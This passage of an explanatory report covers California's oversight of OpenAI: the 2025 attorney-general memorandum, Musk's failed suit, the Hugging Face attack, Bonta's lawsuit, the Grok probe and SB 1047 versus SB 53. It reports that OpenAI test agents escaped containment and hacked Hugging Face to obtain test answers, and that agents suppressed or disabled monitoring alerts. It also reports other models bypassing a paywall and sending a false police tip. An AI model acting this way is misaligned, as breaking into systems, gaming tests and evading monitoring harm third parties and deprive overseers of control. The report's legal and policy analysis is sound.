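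The remaining terms give the attorney general a continuing role. Under paragraph 18, senior leaders of the company must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee twice a year. OpenAI must also provide timely information about its operations. Paragraph 19 requires the Foundation to give at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to any of four changes:

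- a change of control of the company
- a change to the mission in the company's charter
- a charter amendment that takes away the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially weakens its Class N shares
- a move of either headquarters out of California

Under paragraph 20, the attorney general can hire experts to review such a change and charge their reasonable costs to the Foundation. A notice that leaves out material facts does not count as filed, so it does not start the 21-day period.

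In Delaware, Jennings hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company as financial adviser to study the transaction, and Delaware's terms overlap heavily with California's. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same terms on control, safety decisions and the committee, and it mentions advance notice of significant governance changes. It does not mention a headquarters commitment, quarterly meetings or a right to charge the Foundation for experts. Bonta appears to have won those terms for California alone.

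### How strong is the memorandum?

Notice gives the attorney general time to challenge a decision but no power to veto it. If OpenAI announced a move to Texas, Bonta could hire experts at the Foundation's expense and use the 21 days to seek a court order stopping it. He would need a legal ground in either the memorandum or the Supervision Act. Paragraph 1 would be a weak ground for stopping a headquarters move because the directors could cite their duties. He would have a much better case against a sale that stripped the Foundation of control for too little money, since protecting charitable assets is the core of the Act.

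The list of changes that require 21 days' notice also omits a stock market listing. OpenAI could sell shares to the public without giving that notice, provided that the sale did not transfer control or weaken the Class N shares. But a listing would bring in many new shareholders with an interest in profit, and OpenAI was preparing for one in 2026.

The legal status of the terms is open to argument. Most appear under the heading "Representations", meaning statements by OpenAI on which Bonta relied, but the same list begins with "It is therefore agreed". If OpenAI departed from a term, Bonta would call that a broken promise, but OpenAI might answer that it had only described its plans accurately at the time. The wording also varies, from "shall" in some paragraphs to a looser statement in paragraph 12 that OpenAI "will continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers.

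In paragraph 22, Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring, on condition that OpenAI had left out no material facts and that nothing material had changed in its business. If he discovered that OpenAI had misled him, he could argue that his agreement no longer held. But that remedy weakens with time, because a judge would hesitate to undo a structure that new investors have bought into. By March 2026, OpenAI had raised another $122 billion from such investors.

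The memorandum sets no fines and appoints no outside monitor. Under paragraph 24, either side can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI has accepted that court's authority. The Foundation is the only party on OpenAI's side, so Bonta would probably have to enforce the company's commitments through the Foundation's control of it.

Two features favor the state. The memorandum has no end date, and neither side can terminate it without the other's written consent, so it will outlast Bonta's time in office. OpenAI also signed a document stating that the Supervision Act covers nonprofits "such as" its parent, and that the parent holds charitable assets in California. In May, its lawyers had declined to discuss the extent of Bonta's authority. Under paragraph 23, however, both sides keep all their rights in other disputes, so OpenAI could still contest his authority in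 a different case.

### The critics and Bonta's defense

Critics mainly complained that the Foundation could not independently check the company because the same people ran both. OpenAI had said that every member of the nonprofit's board would also serve on the company's board, some only as observers. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest", according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. Orson Aguilar, who runs the advocacy group LatinoProsperity, said the nonprofit was still under the influence of the business it was meant to oversee. Both belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits.

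The memorandum only partly addresses this. Within a year of the recapitalization, one director besides the safety committee's chair must serve only on the Foundation's board. Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on their duties, but the company's own compliance officer helps provide it. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, told CalMatters that the safety committee needed more independence. Robert Bartlett, a professor of law and business at Stanford, thought the deal was meant to give the committee a "pretty active role" and said its value would depend on who sat on it and how close they were to OpenAI.

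In May 2025, Tyler Whitmer of Not for Private Gain had raised a different objection to the outline of the revised plan. He told Obsolete that it would shift enforcement of the mission from the attorneys general to "self interested shareholders". Under Delaware law, shareholders are the ones who can sue a public benefit corporation's directors for neglecting its purpose. Obsolete reported that legal scholars could not find any case of someone enforcing such a purpose. The memorandum partly meets Whitmer's objection by giving California's attorney general a contract he can enforce himself.

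It is harder to judge whether the Foundation got a fair share, because the available valuations measure different things at different dates. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the deal. The petitioners had valued the charitable assets at up to $300 billion, while Robert Weissman of Public Citizen had estimated in October 2024 that control of the business alone was worth at least $30 billion. Bonta relied on OpenAI's representation that the terms were "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view". Investors valued the company at $852 billion in March 2026, when a 26% stake would have been worth about $220 billion, before allowing for dilution by new shares. The Foundation also gave up its claim on profits above the old caps, which could have been worth far more if OpenAI succeeded on the scale its founders imagined.

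Bonta defended the deal as the result of a "robust investigation" and extensive negotiations. He said his office had won concessions to keep charitable assets for their intended purpose and to put safety first, and he promised to keep "a close eye" on the company. The best argument for his choice is that a lawsuit might have failed, leaving him with none of the memorandum's terms. No court had decided whether OpenAI's assets were in a charitable trust that the restructuring would breach, and OpenAI had already given up the part of its first plan that was easiest to attack.

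The critics' best reply is that Bonta settled when OpenAI needed a deal more than he did, since its investors had set deadlines and he faced none. He might have held out for a Foundation board with no overlap, or for a veto over relocation. No one can know whether OpenAI would have agreed, but California charities have won full independence before, as in the Blue Cross case. However, that model produces wealthy foundations with no say in the business, and under it the nonprofit would have lost the power to appoint OpenAI's directors and halt its models.

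### Musk's suit

Musk's lead attorney, Marc Toberoff, attacked the settlement, saying the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI’s unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). In April 2025, Bonta's office had denied Musk's request for relator status, which lets a private person sue in the attorney general's name, so he had to rely on his own claims as a donor.

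Those claims went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves. Gold and Delouya (2026), in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, reported that he wanted the court to make OpenAI pay more than $130 billion to its nonprofit arm, remove both men and unwind the restructuring. Unwinding it would have destroyed the structure on which the memorandum depends.

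On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The time limit was three years for the charitable trust claim and two for unjust enrichment, and the jury found he had known of the conduct by 2021. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the case. The jurors answered only the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

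The verdict therefore left the memorandum in place without confirming that the restructuring was lawful. Two law professors, Harvard's John Coates and New York University's Daniel Hemel, told the court they saw no problem with OpenAI's for-profit arm, but the jury did not have to decide whether they were right. The ruling also does not bind Bonta, who was not a party. Section 12596 of the Government Code gives the attorney general ten years to sue over charitable assets, far longer than Musk had. In theory, Bonta could still challenge the 2019 creation of the for-profit business until 2029, though having accepted the 2025 structure would make that awkward.

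*Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, a commentary from the University of Western Australia, concludes from the trial that it is hard to rely on private individuals to enforce the rules for nonprofits. In practice, that leaves enforcement to the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

### Has Bonta used the memorandum?

In early May 2026, before the verdict, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition urged Bonta to revisit the agreement before OpenAI sold shares to the public and to check whether the Foundation was keeping its commitments, according to a press release from the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group. The coalition also complained about Cerebras, a chipmaker that does business with OpenAI. Altman, Brockman, the OpenAI director Adam D'Angelo and the co-founder Ilya Sutskever all held shares in Cerebras, which the coalition called "evidence of self-dealing" in its letter, ArcaMax reported.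 The complaint relied on section 5233 of the Corporations Code, which restricts deals between a charity and its directors, not on a breach of the memorandum. As of December 2026, Bonta has not announced a decision to reopen the deal.

Then, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The memorandum was an obvious basis for a response, since the safety committee's remit covers the development of models as well as their release. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter item relaying Politico's reporting, noted that the agreement had required security commitments from the company. It quoted Bonta saying his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", and that engagement may include the quarterly meetings.

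In public, though, Bonta has relied on other powers. His subpoena announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026), listed his past work on AI at length but did not mention the memorandum. He sued OpenAI in November under the UCL and for public nuisance, not for breach of the agreement.

The memorandum's terms suggest why. To win a claim over the safety committee, Bonta would have to show that OpenAI had denied the committee its powers. Showing that the committee had those powers and failed to prevent an attack would not be enough. Paragraph 18 entitles him to timely information in connection with meetings, but with a subpoena he can demand specific documents, and a judge can enforce it. Under the UCL he can also seek penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, which the memorandum does not provide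 for.

Bonta's lawsuit covers the OpenAI Foundation, which the memorandum left in charge. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reported that he is suing both the Foundation and the company and seeking penalties from each. Any penalty the Foundation paid would come out of the charitable assets he is responsible for protecting.

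## What can the attorney general do when an AI system causes harm?

The attorney general can warn a company, investigate it or sue it. He needs almost no proof to send a warning or open an investigation, but neither forces a company to change how it works. In a lawsuit he must prove that the company broke the law, and a judge can then order it to change and to pay. Attorney General Rob Bonta warned and investigated OpenAI before suing it in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, in *People v. OpenAI*.

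### Warnings

In early 2025, Attorney General Bonta issued two legal advisories on AI, one of them addressed to health care, explaining how he reads existing law. *California's AG Warns Businesses State Is Not AI 'Wild West'* (Clough, 2025) reported his message that California already had laws covering the technology. An advisory creates no new legal duties. But judges consider willfulness when they set penalties under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), and a company will struggle to claim it didn't know a law applied to its product after the state has publicly said so.

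The attorney general can send warning letters to specific companies. In August 2025, Bonta and 44 other attorneys general wrote to 12 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, after reports of sexually inappropriate conversations between chatbots and children. They wrote that the companies had a legal obligation to children as consumers, according to *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*, from the California Attorney General's Office.

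A letter from the attorney general can bring results when a company wants to stay on good terms with the state. After his September 2025 letter to OpenAI about chatbots and suicide, Bonta told Bloomberg News that the company was working urgently on changes to ChatGPT. OpenAI had other reasons to cooperate, because it was facing a lawsuit over a teenager's death and needed Bonta not to oppose its restructuring. The dispute over ChatGPT's effect on children continued, and by November 2026 at least eight states were suing over it, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

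A cease-and-desist letter is a blunter warning, demanding that a company stop doing something. It has no legal force, and a company that refuses risks only the lawsuit it would have faced anyway. The attorneys general of Iowa and 14 other states sent OpenAI such a demand over its cyberattack tests. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) did not list California among them, and Bonta chose to demand documents instead.

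### Subpoenas and the Hugging Face attack

The attorney general can use an investigative subpoena to demand records and testimony before he files any suit. Under Government Code section 11180 and the sections that follow, he does not have to show that the company probably broke the law. If the company objects, a judge considers whether the investigation is within the attorney general's authority, whether the demand is specific enough and whether the records are reasonably relevant. Even a company that loses can withhold confidential communications with its lawyers, and it can spend months arguing over what else it must produce.

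The attack that led to Bonta's subpoena happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models. Its AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. About 700 agents carried out the attack over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. The agents accessed five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. Bonta alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later, and that it had ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents had escaped.

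Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served the subpoena on 30 September. The California Department of Justice said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. Bonta sued OpenAI 47 days after serving the subpoena, alleging that it had "thwarted" his investigation by refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. He also accused the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

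The charge of stonewalling is hard to assess from outside. Forty-seven days is a short time for a large document demand, which companies often answer in stages. OpenAI had also told Bonta's office more than it told the public, admitting that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing when it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. But the admission also helps Bonta, because if OpenAI can count the incidents, it can presumably describe them.

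Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK noted that the 80 are losses of control that OpenAI itself reported, not separately confirmed cyberattacks. The count does not show how serious each incident was.

Bonta could sue OpenAI without first winning the argument over the subpoena. The most immediate benefit of filing may be discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial. As a plaintiff, he can now question OpenAI's staff under oath and demand internal documents, and a judge will rule on disputes.

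### The Unfair Competition Law

Courts treat "unlawful", "unfair" and "fraudulent" in the UCL as separate grounds, so Bonta needs to prove only one. He also does not have to show that anyone lost money, which private plaintiffs have had to do since voters passed Proposition 64 in 2004.

Under the unlawful limb, a plaintiff borrows another law and treats a violation of it as unfair competition. IBTimes UK reported the state's claim that OpenAI allowed its agents to access other organizations' systems without authorization. An obvious law to borrow would be section 502 of the Penal Code, California's computer crime law, which punishes people who knowingly access computers without permission. The "knowingly" requirement would be difficult to meet, because although OpenAI knew that its models could hack, no one has alleged that its staff chose Hugging Face as a target.

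AB 316, a 2025 law, stops AI developers from answering that kind of claim by arguing that their system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm or that something else caused it. This helps explain why Bonta insists that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction.

To prove a fraudulent business practice under California's Unfair Competition Law, the attorney general must show that a statement was likely to deceive the public. Unlike in an ordinary fraud case, he does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that anyone relied on the statement. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its tests while it removed safeguards from experimental models and broke its own internal policies. NPR noted that OpenAI admitted after the attack that it did not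 monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

OpenAI might reply that blog posts about its research are not advertising. The California Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), which concerned Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The court held that a company's factual claims about its own operations, made to promote its sales, can count as commercial speech, which the UCL covers. A better defense for OpenAI is that it had warned the public about AI-powered cyberattacks for years. Bonta uses those warnings to show that OpenAI knew the danger, but they also make it harder to argue that the company hid it.

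Courts disagree about what counts as unfair in consumer cases. Some weigh the harm a practice causes against its usefulness. Others require the practice to go against a policy set out in a specific law, or ask whether consumers suffered a substantial injury they could not reasonably have avoided. Hugging Face could hardly have avoided an attack that nobody knew was coming, but it was not buying anything from OpenAI when the agents broke in, so it may not count as a consumer.

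If Bonta proves a violation, the court can order the company to take or stop certain actions (an injunction), return money to the people it took it from (restitution), and pay civil penalties. Since 2024, courts have also been able to make companies give up profits from the misconduct (disgorgement) in the attorney general's UCL cases. The UCL does not provide for damages, so NPR's report that the state asked for "monetary damages" is imprecise. A judge decides these cases without a jury, even when the state seeks penalties, as the California Supreme Court ruled in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020).

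### Public nuisance

A public nuisance claim depends on the danger itself, rather than on a business practice as a UCL claim does. Under sections 3479 and 3480 of the Civil Code, the state must show an interference that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The interference must be substantial and unreasonable, and the defendant must have caused or helped to cause it. The remedy is abatement, an order to remove the danger or pay for its removal.

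California has won one very large case on this theory. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a state appeals court held paint companies liable for lead paint in older homes because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million. But in 2021, an Orange County judge rejected a nuisance claim by local governments against opioid manufacturers, finding that the governments had not proved that misleading marketing led to medically inappropriate prescriptions.

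Both cases concerned products that had already injured large numbers of people. The attack on Hugging Face caused much less damage and ended in July, so Bonta has to argue that the testing is a continuing nuisance. He relies partly on OpenAI's own publications. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, OpenAI published research that found more capable models are harder to supervise. Bonta also points to possible attacks on power grids, hospitals and banks, but a judge may hesitate to find a nuisance based on harm that has not happened.

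The judge would also have to weigh the danger against the value of the testing. Bonta argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe tests. OpenAI could answer that developers must test models without their usual safeguards to learn what the models can do, and that without such tests, they would release models they understood less well. Bonta would reply that he objects to weak containment and monitoring, which OpenAI could have improved without giving up the tests.

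Bonta and OpenAI disagree about who should pay for safety. "Whether it's a car or a toy", Bonta said, companies must not build or test dangerous things without proper safeguards. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had earlier written that society could build resilience to AI in the same way it had made driving safer, with better roads, seat belts and traffic laws. In the California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Bonta rejected the idea that the public should pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. His position is easier to defend for accidents during testing, since the people harmed had not chosen to use the product.

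### Why not SB 53?

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, had been in force for more than six months when the agents attacked Hugging Face. But the caption of Bonta's complaint cites only the UCL and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which covers the abatement of public nuisances. He could still borrow SB 53 through the UCL's unlawful limb, because a caption does not have to list every borrowed law. However, the main news reports on the suit describe a case about misleading statements and unauthorized access, and do not mention SB 53. As of December 2026, Bonta does not appear to have sought penalties under SB 53 from any company.

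Only the attorney general can seek those penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation. A large frontier developer is liable if it:

- fails to publish or send a required document
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about following its own safety framework
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- fails to follow its framework

The attack itself may not be a violation. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, and a catastrophe must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The agents did not come close to causing harm on that scale, and many of the other 80 incidents could fall outside the definition for the same reason. An incident can also qualify if a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a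 test designed to elicit that behavior and materially increases catastrophic risk.

Bonta would have a better case under SB 53's rule that a company must follow its own framework. He already alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, but he would have to match specific failures to specific promises in the published framework, and he says OpenAI has withheld the evidence. SB 53 is also open to a First Amendment challenge, while the UCL's much older ban on misleading business statements would probably survive one. A defeat would weaken SB 53 against every frontier developer. Bonta has not explained why he left out an SB 53 claim, so these reasons are inferences. If discovery turns up a clear breach of the framework, he could ask the court for permission to add one.

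### How large could the penalties be?

Bonta is asking for the UCL's maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company. If each of the 80 incidents counts as one violation, the most they could pay together is 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000, which is negligible for a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

The UCL does not define what counts as a single violation, so the total depends mostly on how the judge counts them. If each misleading statement that reached a customer is a violation, the number could be enormous. The last two rows of the table use a hypothetical number of misled Californian users.

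| What the judge counts | Violations | Maximum for both defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents OpenAI had disclosed publicly | 27 | $135,000 |
| Incidents OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office | 80 | $400,000 |
| Agents that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Misled users, if there were 100,000 | 100,000 | $500 million |
| Misled users, if there were 1 million | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

Penalties can reach large totals. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had charged $1,250 for each misleading communication, and more than 240,000 of these violations survived the appeal. But the company had aimed those materials at doctors and patients who were deciding whether to use the implants. Bonta would have to show that OpenAI's statements about its internal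 tests reached ChatGPT users in a similar way, and few people choose a chatbot because of how its maker runs experiments. The judge must also consider how serious and persistent the misconduct was.

At SB 53's maximum penalty, 80 violations would cost a company $80 million, 200 times the figure under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) for the same incidents. The UCL penalty would be larger only if the judge counted violations by the number of customers misled.

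Bonta's choice of claims against OpenAI suggests that money was not his priority. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Restitution, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed when he sued the carmakers Hyundai and Kia, cited both the UCL and section 17500, the state's false advertising law. Section 17500 adds a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation to the UCL's, so citing it against OpenAI could have doubled the penalty for each misleading statement. He did not cite it in the OpenAI caption, perhaps because it covers statements made to sell something.

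### What an injunction could do

An injunction is the greater threat to OpenAI. It would require the company to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI says it has already strengthened its safeguards, but it can now change them when it likes. Under an injunction, it would need the judge's permission. Each intentional breach would carry a penalty of up to $6,000, with each day of a continuing breach counted separately, and the judge could also punish the company for contempt. A developer racing its rivals would probably mind a court-ordered delay to a training run more than a fine.

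Bonta may not get an injunction. Courts issue injunctions to prevent future harm, so OpenAI can argue that its new safeguards have dealt with the problem. It can also argue that a judge is poorly placed to design tests for software that changes every few months. An order to "monitor adequately" would be too vague to enforce, and a detailed one could soon be out of date.

Many lawsuits of this kind end in a settlement that a judge approves as a binding judgment. That would help Bonta, because OpenAI's 2025 memorandum with him includes safety promises but no fines for breaking them. A settlement could also help OpenAI by sparing its employees from testifying in public about more than 80 incidents.

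No court had ruled on Bonta's accusations against OpenAI by the start of December. A defendant normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond, so OpenAI's first formal answer was not due until at least mid-December. Bonta repeated the accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

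### Is California singling out OpenAI?

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said the company had been open about its investigation and would keep working with Bonta's office.

Bonta's point about the industry has some support, since Anthropic and Meta have both said that their AI systems hacked into places they should not have. Four days before Bonta sued, four advocacy groups filed their own UCL suit in the same court against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reports that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police and that the company's Claude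 model got around a paywall to reach vote-count data in Georgia. The groups seek an injunction but no money. Unlike Bonta, they will have to show that they lost money or property themselves. The California Supreme Court made that easier for advocacy groups in 2023, when it allowed them to count staff time they had diverted to respond to an unfair practice.

Bonta can answer that he has not ignored other AI companies. He said in September that his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. He can also argue that the attack on Hugging Face was unusually large. A company normally cannot escape liability by showing that the state has not yet sued its competitors, unless it can prove that the state chose to sue it for an improper reason.

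No rival has published a count of incidents comparable to OpenAI's 80, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI has lost control of its agents more often than other companies or has looked harder for such cases. If the company that admits the most incidents gets sued, other developers have a reason to record and report less. Bonta could reduce that problem by sending them all the same subpoena.

### The Grok investigation

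An earlier case tested whether Bonta treats companies differently according to their politics. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, spent heavily to elect Donald Trump in 2024 and has often attacked California's Democratic leaders. Around New Year 2026, people on his social network X were using xAI's Grok to turn photos of real women and children into sexualized images.

On 14 January, Newsom publicly called on Bonta to open an investigation, and Bonta announced one the same day. Two days later, Bonta sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it stop creating and distributing the images. He cited the UCL and state laws on child sexual abuse material and sexual deepfakes, and gave the company five days to show what it was doing. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made.

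X had announced on 14 January that it would stop Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. That was before the letter, and regulators abroad were also pressing the company, so Bonta cannot take sole credit for the change. As of December 2026, he does not appear to have sued xAI over the images or announced the end of the investigation.

Bonta acted against xAI within days, at a Democratic governor's public request, but took until September to announce a formal investigation of OpenAI's July attack. Musk's supporters could point to this difference, but the evidence available in each case explains much of it. Anyone could see the Grok images, and some were plainly illegal, while Bonta needed OpenAI's internal records to learn what had gone wrong in its tests. British and European Union regulators, who have no stake in California politics, also opened investigations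 into Grok the same month Bonta acted against xAI.

Bonta has so far gone further against OpenAI, which had negotiated with him for months and signed an agreement to stay in the state, than against Musk's company, xAI. These outcomes do not suggest that he is harder on his party's opponents. But two cases are too few to rule out a political motive, and xAI's quick change to Grok may have removed the most urgent reason to sue.

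## Why did Newsom veto one frontier AI safety bill and sign the next?

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills. Both define a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe, while SB 53 requires them to publish their own safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. Newsom's main stated objection to SB 1047 was that it judged models by size, but SB 53 does the same, so its lighter duties are probably a better explanation for why he signed it.

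### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm". This included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model committing what would be a serious crime if a person did it. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to:

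- protect the model against theft and misuse
- be able to shut it down promptly
- write, publish and follow a safety and security protocol

The protocol had to describe the developer's tests, its safeguards, and the conditions under which it would shut down a model. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it, and the attorney general could ask for the unredacted version. The shutdown requirement covered training and every copy under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded and were running.

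The strictest provision would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model or using it commercially if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. It would have exempted training and reasonable testing. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's audit rules and updated thresholds.

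The attorney general could have sued over any violation and asked for an injunction or damages, but could have sought civil penalties only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty for a first violation would have been 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $100 million if that computing cost $1 billion. For later violations, the maximum would have been 30%. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have compared the developer's protocol with its competitors' protocols.

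### Who supported it and who opposed it

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that frontier AI rules should come from the federal government. Wiener answered that leaving would not help a company, because the bill applied to anyone doing business in the state. Meta, which released its models for anyone to download, argued that developers would stop releasing models this way if they were liable for what other people did with them.

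Anthropic asked for changes to the bill in July, and Wiener made many of them. In August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though parts of it remained "concerning or ambiguous to us" (West Hawaii Today, *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill*, 2024). Elon Musk, whose company xAI the bill would have covered, said it was a tough call but that California should probably pass the bill.

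Several leading Democrats in Congress sided with OpenAI. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker who represented San Francisco, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, and Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley, were among eight House Democrats from California who urged Newsom to veto the bill. They argued that the science of testing models for extreme risks was too immature to support legal duties.

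In *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, Brice (2024) described an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry, which saw that the bill would become a de facto national standard. The Legislature passed it anyway, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Assembly vote was six short of the 54 needed to override a veto, which may help explain why lawmakers did not try.

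### Newsom's argument about size

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and accepted that a California-only law might be justified, especially if Congress did nothing. But he objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He added that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

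The point about small models has some merit. A small model trained on genetic data with a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations might help someone design a pathogen. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power, so a fixed threshold misses a growing number of dangerous models over time. But these are reasons to cover more models, and the veto left the large ones uncovered too. A size threshold also has the advantage that developers can estimate the computing power before training starts, when nobody can yet measure what the model will be able to do.

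Newsom's point about use works best for systems with a fixed purpose, such as software that screens job applicants. A general-purpose model can help a student with chemistry homework or a terrorist with a nerve agent, and its developer cannot know in advance who will ask. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that once a company has built an unsafe system, the state cannot enforce limits on how people use it. His argument is strong for models that anyone can download, but weaker for models that run on the developer's own computers, where the developer can monitor users and cut them off.

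The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face has weakened Newsom's case. It happened during testing, before OpenAI had sold the models involved, so a law on high-risk uses would probably not have covered it. SB 1047 would have required OpenAI to have a security plan before it started training, and to report its agents' escape within 72 hours if the escape "demonstrably" increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed whether the escape met that condition, but the bill at least addressed what went wrong.

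### The working group

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics to help the state develop a better approach. They were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who then led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Li had argued in Fortune that August that SB 1047 would harm American AI research.

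The group's final report, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, came out on 17 June 2025. It took no position on any bill. Its approach was "trust but verify", in which companies disclose how they manage risks and outsiders check what they disclose. The group recommended:

- public information about training data, security, and testing before release
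- protection for whistleblowers, and for outside researchers who test models
- a system for reporting harm that models cause after release

Bommasani and colleagues partly disagreed with the veto message about thresholds. They called measures such as computing power "often imperfect but necessary" and urged the state to keep a way of updating or replacing them. They agreed with Newsom's statement that rules must rest on empirical evidence, but counted modeling, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, so lawmakers would not have to wait for harm to occur. Their eight principles do not include a ban on releasing dangerous models or a shutdown requirement, two of SB 1047's most contested provisions.

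Wiener already had a smaller AI bill, SB 53, before the Legislature. On 9 July 2025 he expanded it to include the group's ideas on transparency, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

### What SB 53 requires

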